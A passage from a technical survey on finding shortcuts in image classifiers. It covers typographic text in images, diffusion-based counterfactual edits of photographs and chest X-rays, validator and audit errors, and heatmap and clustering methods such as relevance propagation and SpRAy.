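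None of this shows whether a model responds to a word's meaning or to its appearance. *Textural or Textual* (Wang and Ma, 2025) introduces a dataset for separating the two, with pairs of words that mean the same but look different and pairs that look alike but differ in meaning. For the clock with the word "taxi", one could write "cab" or "tax" instead. The model is using the meaning if "cab" also pushes the answer toward "taxi", and the shape of the letters if "tax" does.

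Newer tests use more varied text. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) used a generative image editor to write wrong class names into ImageNet photographs in seven styles. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) lists seven such styles, including neon signs, billboards and an obvious watermark. Such text looks as though it belongs in the scene, but an editor that redraws the picture can also change other parts of it, so the original and edited images match less exactly than they would with an overlay.

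### When reading is the task

A model that could not read would get a perfect score on the sticky-note test if it recognized every object. Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues (2025) argue in *Read or Ignore?* that such tests reward models for ignoring text, when many real tasks require a model to recognize objects and read text, as when a driving system has to recognize pedestrians and read traffic signs. They propose a benchmark in which the model has to work out from the question whether to use the text.

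Reading the text in an image is a shortcut if the task is to name the object, but not if the task is to report the text, and the same image can be used for both tasks. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) added the name of a wrong class to ImageNet photographs. In one test the correct answer was the object, and in another it was the written word. Its model takes an instruction along with the image. Telling the model to ignore the text made it more accurate at naming the object, and with other instructions it could report the text instead.

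Suppose an image shows an apple beside a note that says "apple", and the note is edited to say "iPod". A model asked what kind of fruit is in the image should still answer "apple", and if its answer changes, it is relying on a shortcut. The correct answer does change to "iPod" if the question is what the note says.

Some cases are harder because the text is relevant but not conclusive. If someone asks what is in an opaque jar labeled "sugar", the label is the best evidence available, though the jar might contain salt. If the jar is transparent and full of coffee beans, the model should answer "coffee beans" despite the label. A test for this would vary the label and the visibility of the contents independently, and a good model would follow the label only when the contents are hidden.

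## Edits made by generative models and how they fail

A bird pasted into a new scene keeps the lighting of its original photograph, and an overlaid word sits flat on top of the image. A generative model can redraw the ground and the bird's shadow together, or remove a pacemaker from a chest X-ray and fill in the ribs behind it. But the generative model was also trained on collected images, so it may have learned the same correlation that the test is meant to detect in the classifier.

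### Editing by adding noise and removing it

A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise. Its developers take an image $x_0$ and mix it with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the step $t$ increases, so early steps barely disturb the image and the last one leaves only noise. The network learns to predict the noise from the noisy image. Its prediction $\hat\epsilon$ gives a rough guess at the clean image:

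$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

Suppose a pixel has the value 0.5, the noise is 1 and $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.64. The noisy pixel is $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 1 = 1$. If the network predicts noise of 0.9, the estimate of the original value is $(1 - 0.54)/0.8 = 0.575$.

To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step. A text prompt can steer the process. The network predicts the noise once with the prompt and once without, and the program exaggerates the difference by a factor $w$:

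$$\hat\epsilon = \hat\epsilon_{\text{none}} + w\,(\hat\epsilon_{\text{prompt}} - \hat\epsilon_{\text{none}})$$

A model can edit an existing photograph by adding just enough noise to leave the layout intact, then removing the noise under a prompt that describes the change. More noise allows a larger change but preserves less of the original. Many editing methods therefore first look for noise from which the model would reproduce the original, a step called inversion, and start from there with a changed prompt. Another method, inpainting, uses a mask to redraw one region and restore everything outside it.

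Each step uses the whole picture, so new content can match the light and perspective around it. A model can therefore add snow to the leaves of a tree, whereas cutting and pasting would require a photograph of a snowy tree with the same branches. But because each step uses the whole picture, an edit can also change parts unrelated to the cue.

### Edits that start from a caption

Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023), in *LANCE*, automated the choice of the edit as well as the edit itself. Their procedure has four steps:

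1. A captioning model describes the photograph in at least 20 words.
2. A language model changes one element of the caption: the subject, another object, the background, an adjective or the medium (a photo might become a painting).
3. A diffusion model inverts the photograph and redraws it to match the new caption.
4. The classifier labels both pictures.

The language model was LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned on about 600 caption changes written by GPT-3.5. A filter rejected changes that came too close in meaning to the correct label, so that a dog would not become a cat. The tests covered 15 ImageNet classes for which classifiers were known to depend heavily on context. The controls were photographs that the diffusion model reproduced without a change, and edits made after replacing one random word of the caption.

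| Classifier | Original | Reproduced | Random word changed | LANCE edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.9% | 78.8% | 74.0% |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B) | 85.4% | 85.4% | 81.9% | 79.0% |
| ConvNeXt | 85.4% | 85.2% | 85.8% | 81.2% |
| CLIP | 56.3% | 55.9% | 50.1% | 48.3% |

Prabhu and colleagues conclude from the second column that the image generation process did not cause the drops. This control is too mild to show that, because reproducing a picture changes it much less than editing it does. On a standard measure of how far a set of images departs from the originals, the reproductions scored 13.6 and the edits 55.4. A proper placebo edit would change the picture as much as a real edit does, for example by replacing one forest with another.

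Another possible explanation for the drop in accuracy is that some edits made the original label wrong. Fifteen people rated 50 of the edited pictures and found the original label still plausible for 95% of them. If the ResNet-50 had gone from right to wrong on every picture whose label no longer fit, that would explain about 4 points of its 5.8-point drop. The same assumption would explain ConvNeXt's entire 4.2-point drop. This worst case is unlikely, since a classifier often still gives the original label, but Prabhu and colleagues are too quick to dismiss these failures as rare when the effect they measure is about as small.

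The procedure kept an edited picture only if CLIP scored it closer to the new caption than to the old one. This selects pictures in which CLIP responds strongly to the edit, so CLIP's 8-point drop may overstate its sensitivity relative to the other classifiers.

Turning a car into a bus changed the ResNet-50's probability for "seat belt" by an average of 31 percentage points, although the belt was still there. For a picture of a boy hanging from a metal bar on a snowy playground, the model's top prediction was "ski". Removing the snow raised the probability of the correct answer, "horizontal bar", from 14% to 68%.

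The paper's leading example is harder to interpret. A ResNet-50 recognized a dog sled pulled by huskies, but when schnauzers pulled it, the network predicted "standard schnauzer" with 80% probability. Prabhu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the network relied on the breed to predict "dog sled". But "standard schnauzer" is also an ImageNet class, so both labels were correct. The network may have relied on huskies to recognize the sled, or the schnauzers may just have been easier to recognize than the sled. Replacing the huskies with an animal that has no class of its own would help distinguish these explanations.

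### Taking out a pacemaker

With medical images, researchers often know in advance which cue to suspect. A pacemaker is a sign of treatment for heart disease, so a classifier could use it to diagnose an enlarged heart. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios and colleagues, 2024) introduces FastDiME, an editor that adds or removes such cues.

Instead of a text prompt, FastDiME uses a classifier trained to recognize pacemakers, separate from the one under test. At every denoising step, it adjusts the image to move this guide classifier's output toward "no pacemaker", while a penalty keeps the image close to the original. An older method, DiME, ran a complete denoising process at every step to get an image clean enough for the guide to classify. FastDiME uses the rough guess $\hat x_0$ instead, which takes a single calculation. It edited 1,000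 photographs of faces in 46 minutes, compared with 12 hours for DiME.

The editor also makes its own mask. About halfway through the edit, it starts comparing its current estimate with the original image, marks the pixels that differ most, and restores the rest. This suits cues confined to a small area, such as a pacemaker or a tube, but a cue spread over the whole image, such as a scanner's contrast setting, would need a different approach.

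The guide has to detect the pacemaker and not the disease, or the editor will change both. Weng and colleagues trained it only on patients with the disease. Because everyone in that group is sick, other signs of illness are less useful for predicting whether a patient has a pacemaker. The guide can also cause the editor to change too little. It stops steering the edit once its prediction changes, which sometimes happens before the picture visibly changes. Weng and colleagues found that this caused most of the failed edits.

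### Testing the editor on shortcuts of known strength

To test whether an edit measures reliance on pacemakers, Weng and colleagues trained classifiers that should rely on them to different degrees. They built three training sets by choosing which X-rays to include. In the first, all patients with an enlarged heart had a pacemaker and none of the others did. In the second, the shares were 75% and 25%, and in the third both were 50%, so the pacemaker carried no information about the diagnosis. They did the same for pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, using chest drains as the shortcut because doctors treat the condition by inserting one. If the method works, the measured effect should rise with the strength of the correlation.

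The table gives the average change in the predicted probability of the disease, first regardless of sign and then separately for removing and adding the cue. The third column is the area under the ROC curve (AUC) on balanced test images, where the cue does not help.

| Shortcut | Share of sick patients with it in training | AUC, balanced test | Absolute change | Change on removal | Change on addition |
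|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker | 100% | 0.58 | 0.36 | −0.40 | +0.26 |
| Pacemaker | 75% | 0.71 | 0.15 | −0.14 | +0.03 |
| Pacemaker | 50% | 0.73 | 0.12 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| Chest drain | 100% | 0.65 | 0.13 | −0.04 | +0.22 |
| Chest drain | 75% | 0.73 | 0.07 | −0.01 | +0.10 |
| Chest drain | 50% | 0.71 | 0.03 | +0.01 | +0.02 |

The absolute change rises with the correlation for both shortcuts, as it did for rulers in photographs of skin lesions (0.09, 0.10 and 0.19) and for smiles in a classifier of age (0.14, 0.17 and 0.32). These results show only that the method puts three classifiers in the right order. Weng and colleagues selected real X-rays instead of drawing the shortcut in, so patients with pacemakers may have differed in other ways, and nobody knows how large the effect should have been.

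For pacemakers, the absolute change in score was 0.12 even in the classifier that had no reason to use them, and only 0.15 in the classifier at the middle level. The signed changes separate the two much better, since removing the pacemaker lowered the middle-level classifier's score by 0.14 and hardly changed the other's.

Editing in both directions also gives a rough estimate of how much the editing itself changes the score. Suppose every edit shifts the score by $a$, and the cue's presence raises it by $b$. Then removal changes the score by $a - b$ and addition by $a + b$. For the most biased pacemaker classifier, this gives $a = -0.07$ and $b = 0.33$, so most of the effect comes from the pacemaker. In the balanced classifier of age, removing a smile lowered the score by 0.09 and adding one lowered it by 0.04, which gives $a = -0.065$ and $b = 0.025$. More than half of the drop after removing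 a smile was therefore probably a side effect of redrawing the face. The calculation is crude because it uses probabilities instead of logits.

The most biased classifier clearly used chest drains or something that came with them, since its AUC dropped from 0.98 on test images with the training correlation to 0.65 on balanced ones. Yet removing the drain lowered its score by only 0.04, perhaps because the editor left enough of the thin tube for the classifier to recognize. Testing only removal would have suggested that the drain hardly mattered.

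### Taking out the disease and leaving the drain

*RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2024) instead removes the pneumothorax and keeps the drain, so the correct label changes from positive to negative. A classifier that relies on the drain will still predict positive. This is the relevant case for patient care, since a doctor may want to know whether the air has gone while the drain is still in place.

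Changing a disease in a chest X-ray without changing the medical devices is hard, because the two nearly always appear together. Pérez-García and colleagues trained their diffusion model on 487,680 chest X-rays from three collections, and it still learned this correlation. When they used the LANCE method, which takes a prompt but no mask, removing a disease could also remove the devices, and adding a disease moved the borders of the lungs. Another editor, DiffEdit, finds the region to change automatically, but its masks often missed small or complex abnormalities and sometimes included the devices. Even with hand-drawn masks, DiffEdit could leave sharp edges.

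RadEdit uses two masks. The edit mask $m_{\text{edit}}$ marks where the prompt applies, and the keep mask $m_{\text{keep}}$ marks what must not change. At each step, the program follows the prompt only inside the edit mask:

$$\hat\epsilon = m_{\text{edit}} \odot \hat\epsilon_{\text{guided}} + (1 - m_{\text{edit}}) \odot \hat\epsilon_{\text{none}}$$

It then takes a denoising step and puts the original back inside the keep mask:

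$$x_{t-1} \leftarrow m_{\text{keep}} \odot x^{\text{orig}}_{t-1} + (1 - m_{\text{keep}}) \odot x_{t-1}$$

Here $x^{\text{orig}}_{t-1}$ is the original image with the noise level of that step. Most of the X-ray lies in neither mask, and the model can make small adjustments there without a prompt, which lets RadEdit avoid a seam around the edited area. The prompt strength $w$ is 15, high enough to remove the disease completely, and the edit mask stops the prompt from affecting anything else.

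The method assumes that the disease and the device lie mostly in different places. A chest drain fits this assumption poorly because its tip is meant to sit in the space where the air collects. The second formula gives the keep mask priority wherever the masks overlap, so some air right beside the tube might remain in the edited image.

Pérez-García and colleagues show that a detector still predicts a pneumothorax after an edit removes it but leaves the chest drain. They also show that a COVID-19 detector, whose positive and negative training X-rays came from different hospitals, still predicts the disease after an edit removes its signs from the lungs but leaves the hospital's marker.

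Incomplete edits can cause opposite errors in the two kinds of test. If FastDiME leaves half a pacemaker in the image, the classifier's prediction may not change, and the test will miss a shortcut. If RadEdit leaves some of the pneumothorax, a sound classifier will still correctly report it, and the test will falsely detect a shortcut. RadEdit's results therefore depend more than FastDiME's on complete removal.

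*RoentMod* (2025), another editor for chest X-rays, addresses shortcuts in which a classifier uses one disease as evidence of another. For example, fluid around the lungs often accompanies an enlarged heart, so a classifier might raise its score for an enlarged heart when fluid is present. Adding fluid to an X-ray with a normal heart would test this. Such edits are difficult to make and to judge because fluid can hide the heart's outline, which is the evidence the classifier ought to use.

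### How often edits fail

An edit can fail by leaving the cue unchanged, changing something else along with it, or damaging the object. Alavi counted such failures in a pilot with 200 images from each dataset. The datasets included Waterbirds, a version of Waterbirds with an added watermark, and UrbanCars, where the background and a second object both predict the type of car. These datasets come with exact outlines of the objects, and separate detectors could check whether the background or the watermark had changed.

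The pilot compared three editors. The first, InstructPix2Pix, redraws the whole picture according to a written instruction. The second does the same and then pastes the original object back. The third finds the object and repaints only its surroundings with the inpainting version of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Both diffusion models date from 2022, so newer ones may do better. A validator, the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL, accepted an edit if it judged that the object was unchanged and that the edit had taken place.

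| Dataset | Editor | Accepted | Target reached, of accepted | Object altered, of accepted | Usable, of all edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | InstructPix2Pix | 40.0% | 30.0% | 63.7% | 6.0% |
| Waterbirds | with object pasted back | 84.0% | 35.1% | 0% | 29.5% |
| Waterbirds | inpainting | 88.0% | 53.4% | 0% | 47.0% |
| UrbanCars | InstructPix2Pix | 21.5% | 41.9% | 81.4% | 0.5% |
| UrbanCars | with object pasted back | 60.0% | 44.2% | 0% | 26.5% |
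| UrbanCars | inpainting | 53.5% | 78.5% | 0% | 42.0% |

The success rate of the edits depended heavily on the kind of cue. Inpainting produced the intended background in 48% to 79% of attempts, depending on the dataset. Replacing the second object in UrbanCars worked in 18% to 27% of attempts. Adding or removing a watermark worked in at most 9% of attempts with any of the three editors. Overlaying a watermark takes one line of arithmetic, so a diffusion model is the wrong tool for that edit.

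Protecting the object almost eliminated damage to it. In a later, larger test with protection, the object changed in one of about 6,900 accepted edits. However, the protected bird keeps the lighting of its old surroundings, as it does after cutting and pasting.

In that larger test, only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the type of background. This somewhat understates the editors' ability, because some edits had other aims, such as adding a sailboat. The placebo, which repainted the same region from a description of what was already there, also changed the type of background in up to 23% of cases. On the birds with watermarks, when the aim was to add something, the placebo changed the background type slightly more often (16.7%) than the real edit (13.9%). Comparing the two can then show no effect even if the classifier depends entirely on the background.

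Unintended changes to other parts of the image are harder to count because the checker has to know what to look for. When Prabhu and colleagues edited a picture of a woman to make her a lifeguard, the generative model also made the person muscular and changed the apparent gender. Alavi had the same problem when testing a hair-color classifier suspected of using gender. Models used to check the edits flagged 11 of the 33 edits toward "a man" as having changed the hair color or the person. Few of the blond people in that dataset are men, so a generator trained on similar pictures may well darken the hair when it draws a man, in which case a lower score for "blond" would be correct.

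### What a validator can miss

On Waterbirds, the validator marked inpainting as applied in 92.5% of the 200 edits. It gave overall approval to 176, of which 94 had the target background. Only 7 of the other 24 edits had it. The validator therefore approved 93% of the successful edits and 83% of the unsuccessful ones, so its approval is weak evidence that the background changed.

With the unprotected editor on UrbanCars, the filter was no better at detecting damage. It accepted 35 of the 162 pictures in which the car had been redrawn and 8 of the 38 in which the car was intact, about one in five in each case. Some of the 35 false accepts may still have the right label, because the damage rule compared pixels and a redrawn car can still be the same type of car. A second set of models, which judged object identity, flagged only 16% of the accepted edits.

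Some validators compare numbers instead of answering questions. LANCE and RadEdit turn both pictures and both captions into lists of numbers and check whether the picture changed in the same direction as the caption:

$$S = \frac{\Delta I \cdot \Delta T}{\lVert\Delta I\rVert\,\lVert\Delta T\rVert}$$

Here $\Delta I$ is the difference between the two pictures' lists, and $\Delta T$ is the difference between the two captions' lists. RadEdit discards edits with a score below 0.2. Because the formula divides by the size of both changes, a small change in the right direction can score as high as a complete one, so an edit that only half removes a pneumothorax could pass.

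A validator is even less reliable when a network is trained to make edits that pass it. Alavi trained a network to change a classifier's output as much as possible while CLIP still recognized the object. On pictures of cats and dogs, the accepted edits replaced 70% to 99% of the image with nearly the same pattern of stripes and green texture every time. CLIP chose only between "cat" and "dog", and it gave the original class a probability of 0.53 to 0.60, just above the required 0.5. It accepted 79% of the edits that had altered the animal, and 92% in a similar experiment with birds. Adding options such as "an abstract pattern" and raising the threshold to 0.8 made it stricter, but it then rejected 36% of the undamaged cats and dogs, up from 15%.

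The validator can also rely on the shortcut being tested. CLIP's accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds was 71% in Alavi's experiments. If CLIP checks whether an edited picture still shows a waterbird, it may reject birds on land because the water is gone. Those pictures are also the most likely to mislead the classifier, so discarding them makes the classifier look better than it is.

False accepts do more harm when the edited pictures are used as training data. In one of Alavi's experiments, training on exact background swaps gave a worst-group accuracy of 93%, although a watermark still predicted the class. When 5% of the edits also swapped in a bird of the other class and kept the old label, worst-group accuracy fell to 63%. These wrong edits made the bird a less reliable predictor of the label, while the watermark still matched the label.

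### Correcting an estimate with an audit

An audit checks a random sample of the accepted edits more carefully than the validator did, ideally with human judges who do not know the classifier's answers. Let $\delta$ be the share of accepted edits that altered the object or the label, and let $F_{\text{acc}}$ be the flip rate over all accepted edits. The flip rate over the valid ones, $F$, is what the test should report. It cannot exceed the value it would have if every flip came from a valid edit:

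$$F \le \frac{F_{\text{acc}}}{1-\delta}$$

Suppose 120 of 1,000 accepted edits flip the prediction, and auditors find that 10% of the accepted edits are damaged. That leaves 900 valid edits. $F$ is 120/900, or 13.3%, if none of the damaged edits flipped the prediction, and 20/900, or 2.2%, if all 100 did. The auditors can narrow this range by recording how often the damaged edits flipped the prediction. If 60% did, they account for 60 of the 120 flips, and the best estimate of $F$ is 60/900, or 6.7%.

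The audit covers only a sample of edits, so $\delta$ is uncertain. If 50 audited edits are all fine, the true share of damaged ones could still be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence. Alavi uses this upper limit in place of $\delta$ and drops a type of edit if the limit exceeds 15%. The corrected flip rate plus the error rate on unedited images, with a margin for chance, then gives an upper limit on the error rate after the edit. On held-out birds, this limit on error held in all 20 cases but was loose, at 7.8% to 8.9% when the classifiers' actual error was 1.6% to 1.8%.

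The model used to audit edits can also be wrong. Alavi first used CLIP to check whether a crop of the object still belonged to its class, but this test flagged 2% to 14% of the unedited photographs. The revised audit counted an edit as bad only if it changed CLIP's result or if another model classified the object as no longer the same.

This correction covers only damaged objects. Edits that never took place need another one, and in the pilot they were the larger problem. Suppose 20% of the accepted background edits flip the prediction, but only 53% changed the background, and the failed ones flip 2% of predictions, like a placebo. Then

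$$F = \frac{0.20 - 0.47 \times 0.02}{0.53} \approx 0.36$$

so the uncorrected rate would miss almost half of the effect. The 20% and the 2% are invented, but the 53% is what inpainting achieved on Waterbirds. The formula assumes that the photographs on which the edit worked are otherwise like the rest. They may not be. Repainting a forest as a lake is probably easier when the bird is small and there is a lot of forest to repaint, and a classifier may depend more on the background in exactly those pictures.

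## What unedited photographs can and cannot show

Unedited photographs have no editing artifacts, such as seams or a partly removed pacemaker, and nobody has to check whether an edit has also changed the bird it was meant to preserve. Researchers therefore also use them to search for shortcuts. They compute heatmaps, or they sort the photographs by cue and compare the classifier's results. These methods can reveal shortcuts that nobody would have thought to test with an edit, but they share a weakness because two real photographs almost never differ in only one cue.

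### How relevance propagation makes a heatmap

The heatmaps that exposed the horse tag came from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that divides a classifier's score $f(x)$ among the pixels so that the shares $R_p$ add up to it:

$$\sum_p R_p = f(x)$$

The method works backward from the output. Each neuron $j$ in a network adds up contributions $z_{ij}$ from the neurons below it, where a contribution is the value of neuron $i$ times the weight of its connection to $j$. The basic rule passes the relevance of $j$ down in proportion to these contributions:

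$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 2 and received contributions of 3 and 1 from two neurons below it. Those neurons then get relevances of 1.5 and 0.5. If the contributions were 3 and −2, they would get 6 and −4, and these shares grow without limit as the contributions get closer to canceling. Practical versions of the rule prevent this. One adds a constant $\epsilon$ to the absolute value of the denominator, which is the sum of the contributions. Another, which Lapuschkin and colleagues used for their deep network, handles positive and negative contributions separately and would give 4 and −2 in the second example. The same network can therefore produce different heatmaps for the same photograph, depending on the rule.

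To find out whether the heatmaps meant anything, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, an earlier paper on the same two PASCAL VOC models, replaced regions of an image with random content, one after another, starting with the most relevant. With $x^{(i)}$ for the image after $i$ of $I$ steps, they measured the average drop in the score:

$$A = \frac{1}{I}\sum_{i=1}^{I}\big(f(x) - f(x^{(i)})\big)$$

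Replacing regions in random order caused a smaller drop. This is a good control because both orders use the same kind of replacement. For the Fisher vector model, the best heatmaps by this measure came from a version with $\epsilon = 100$, in which the pixel shares no longer add up to the score. So the evidence that these heatmaps are trustworthy itself comes from edits, though crude ones.

Even a correct heatmap shows only where the relevant part of an image is, not which property of it matters to the classifier. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* that heatmap methods can miss a classifier's sensitivity to the size of an object, the colors of the whole picture, or the absence of something. If a classifier answers "healthy" because there is no chest drain, the heatmap has no drain to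 mark.

### Comparing relevance outside and inside the object

Inspecting heatmaps one by one takes a long time, so Bach and colleagues reduced each of them to a single number. PASCAL VOC comes with boxes that annotators drew around the objects. If $P_{\text{in}}$ is the set of pixels inside the box and $P_{\text{out}}$ the set outside, the outside-inside ratio is

$$\mu = \frac{\frac{1}{|P_{\text{out}}|}\sum_{q \in P_{\text{out}}} R_q}{\frac{1}{|P_{\text{in}}|}\sum_{p \in P_{\text{in}}} R_p}$$

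A high ratio suggests that the classifier uses a lot of context. The Fisher vector model generally had higher ratios than the deep network. Its ratios were highest for boats and aeroplanes, and also high for chairs, dining tables, potted plants and sofas, which tend to appear in the same rooms. The ratio was low for bicycles, cars and motorbikes. All three appear on streets, so a street does not help to tell them apart.

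A low ratio does not show that the classifier recognizes the object properly. The Fisher vector model ignored the shape of sheep but had a low ratio for them because it responded to the texture of wool, which is inside the box. The box can also contain a lot of background, as when an aeroplane is photographed at an angle during takeoff.

The ratio also depends on the size of the object, because it compares the average relevance per pixel outside and inside the box around the object. Suppose 60% of the relevance is inside the box and 40% outside. If the box covers a fifth of the picture, the ratio is $(40/80)/(60/20) \approx 0.17$. If it covers four fifths, the ratio is $(40/20)/(60/80) \approx 2.7$, although the context contributes the same share of the score. So a small object in a wide landscape can have a low ratio even when the landscape matters a lot.

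By this measure, "aeroplane" was one of the classes for which the deep network used the least context.

### The padding around the aeroplanes

The deep network accepts only square images, and most photographs are not square. Lapuschkin and colleagues shrank each photograph to 256 pixels on its longer side and filled the rest of the square by repeating the pixels at the photograph's border. For an aeroplane in flight, this usually adds a plain blue strip above and below. The network had learned to use such strips as evidence for "aeroplane". The researchers had not noticed this when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes.

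They found it with spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which groups similar heatmaps so that a person only has to look at the groups. It has four steps:

1. Compute a heatmap for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size, here 20 × 20.
3. Link each heatmap to the $k$ others that resemble it most, and record the links in a table $W$, with 1 for a link and 0 for none.
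4. Compute the eigenvalues of the matrix $L = D - W$, where $D$ lists the number of links of each heatmap, and use them to decide which groups are worth inspecting.

The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of groups with no links between them. Real groups usually have a few links, so their eigenvalues are only close to zero, and a sudden jump to the next eigenvalue indicates how many groups there are. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a rescaled version of $L$ to compare classes with different numbers of images. The eigenvalues for "aeroplane" had unusually large jumps, and one small group of heatmaps had its relevance along the top and bottom borders.

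The researchers then tested the suspicion by changing the padding. On aeroplane photographs, every alternative to repeating the border pixels lowered the average score for "aeroplane". Random noise lowered it most, followed by strips in a random plain color and then sky-blue strips. On photographs of other things, noise also lowered the aeroplane score, but plain strips in a fitting color raised it. Padding had more effect at the top and bottom (tested on about 3,800 wide photographs) than at the sides (tested on about 900 tall ones), probably because a camera pointed at an aeroplane tilts upward and leaves out the roofs and trees.

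The comparison between blue and random colors is the most informative, since both edits add a plain strip. Noise could disturb almost any classifier, and cropping the photograph to a square also makes the aeroplane larger. Even the colored strips are imperfect, because they can create a sharp line where they meet the photograph, and the network reacted strongly to such transitions between plain areas.

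Someone planning edits probably wouldn't have started with the padding, since it isn't part of the photograph. The idea to edit it came from the grouped heatmaps, and the edits showed that the padding affected the classifier's predictions.

SpRAy has trouble when a cue changes position between images. For the Fisher vector model, it split the tagged horse pictures into two groups, portrait and landscape, probably because the tag was in a different place in each. In *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables*, Hinns and Martens (2024) criticize the method for depending on cues in consistent positions. Images with a watermark that could appear anywhere might not form a group.

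Grouping images can also miss rare cues. Lapuschkin and colleagues link each image to $k$ others, where $k$ is the natural logarithm of the number of images, or about 7 for 1,000 images. If only five of the 1,000 show a cue, each can link to at most four others that show it. At least three of its links must go to images without the cue, so the five cannot form a separate group.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compares methods for correcting shortcuts. Most of these methods require labels showing which training images contain the misleading cue. The researchers ran those methods twice, once with the true labels and once with labels from SpRAy, the only automated detection method they tested. They conclude that SpRAy struggles when the features are complex or when very few images break the correlation, but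 they know of no broadly suitable alternative except labeling by hand. SpRAy worked well on an easy problem in which half of the images of the digit 0 were red and all other images were white. The heatmaps for 0 formed two distinct groups, one for color and one for shape.

### Whether explanations expose a shortcut nobody suspects

The horse tag was a visible mark in a fifth of the horse photographs, which is a favorable case for heatmaps. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested harder cases in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs after adding an artifact (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the images of one class.

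To confirm that a classifier relied on the artifact, they added it to images that the classifier did not already assign to that class, and counted how often the prediction changed to it. With $x^0$ for the original image, $x^1$ for the version with the artifact and $j$ for the class, this spurious score is

$$SC = P\big(\hat y(x^1) = j \mid \hat y(x^0) \neq j\big)$$

The score is a flip rate that counts flips in one direction only. A classifier was called "spurious" if its score was above 0.85 and "normal" if its score was below 0.1 for all three artifacts and every class. An edit thus provided the ground truth for judging the explanations. This is reasonable here because the same operation had created the shortcut in the training images.

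The researchers tested three kinds of explanation: heatmaps from four methods, scores for how much the output depends on a named concept, and rankings of the training images that most influenced a prediction. When they knew what to look for, heatmaps and concept scores revealed the tag and the stripes but did less well with the blur. To imitate a developer who suspects nothing, they used images without the artifact to compare explanations from normal classifiers and classifiers that had learned to rely on it. None of the methods reliably distinguished the two. This test is severe because a heatmap cannot mark a tag that isn't in the picture, but a developer with only a few images could easily face it.

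Heatmaps could also falsely suggest that a normal classifier depended on an artifact when the artifact was in the picture. So a developer who sees a bright spot on a tag still doesn't know whether removing the tag would change the classifier's output.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Some saw explanations and others saw only predictions, and only some were warned about possible artifacts. None of the explanations helped unwarned participants detect the shortcut. For those who were warned, only the concept scores helped, and only when the artifacts were visible, but the warning had already told them most of what they needed to discover. About half of the participants had never trained a model, so specialists might do better.

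*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, also from 2022, has a more optimistic subtitle, "Some Post-Hoc Explanations May be Effective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlations". But even if explanations of sound and faulty classifiers differ measurably, a developer usually has only one classifier and nothing to compare it with.

These results don't conflict with the discovery of the padding, because relevance propagation was not among the four heatmap methods and the participants did not get heatmaps sorted into groups. But they suggest that finding nothing odd in a handful of heatmaps is poor evidence that a classifier has no shortcut.

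### Photographs that show the cue without the object

Tests can sometimes use existing photographs. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) collected real pictures for *Spurious Features Everywhere* that show a cue without the object it usually accompanies, such as a bird feeder with no hummingbird. They call a cue harmful if it alone can make the classifier predict that object.

To find candidates, they split the logit of each class into parts. The researchers looked at how the features of a ResNet-50, multiplied by their weights for class $k$, vary across the training images of the class and used principal component analysis to find the main directions of variation. The logit is then a constant plus one contribution from each direction:

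$$f_k(x) = c_k + \sum_l \alpha_l^{(k)}(x)$$

For "hummingbird", one contribution was large for pictures with a feeder. A feeder is fully visible in 15% of the training photographs of that class and partly visible in another 15%.

A person then judged ten components per class. For each component, the person saw the five training images with the largest contribution, heatmaps, and an artificial picture that the researchers had optimized to maximize the contribution. If that picture showed a feeder and no bird, the component was suspicious. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and a second person checked the results. They found 322 suspicious features in 233 classes.

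They then used these components to search the web for photographs of the cue alone, and four ImageNet classifiers assigned some of these photographs to the class that the cue accompanies. The components came from only one network, so the other networks' errors show that the shortcuts are not unique to it.

ImageNet has no class for bird feeders, so every available label for a picture of an empty feeder is wrong, and "hummingbird" may just be the closest. The pictures of bees on a feeder are better evidence, because "bee" is a class and the classifiers still labeled these pictures "hummingbird" with the bees in plain view. The collection can't show how often feeders cause mistakes, because the search favored photographs that produced a strong response in the first network. The rate would probably be lower in a random sample of feeder pictures.

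### Photographs sorted by background

The 2024 dataset CounterAnimal sorts unedited photographs of 45 kinds of animal by whether the background is typical for the animal. According to *SwordBench* (2026), which uses the dataset, CLIP models do decently on typical backgrounds and significantly worse on unusual ones, which indicates that they rely partly on the background.

In unedited photographs, the animals may differ along with their surroundings. Ptarmigans are white in winter and brown in summer, so photographs taken in snow and on summer grass show birds of different colors. An animal in an unusual place may also be farther away or partly hidden. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that, for the models it tested, reliance on the background cannot be the only cause of the reported differences in accuracy.

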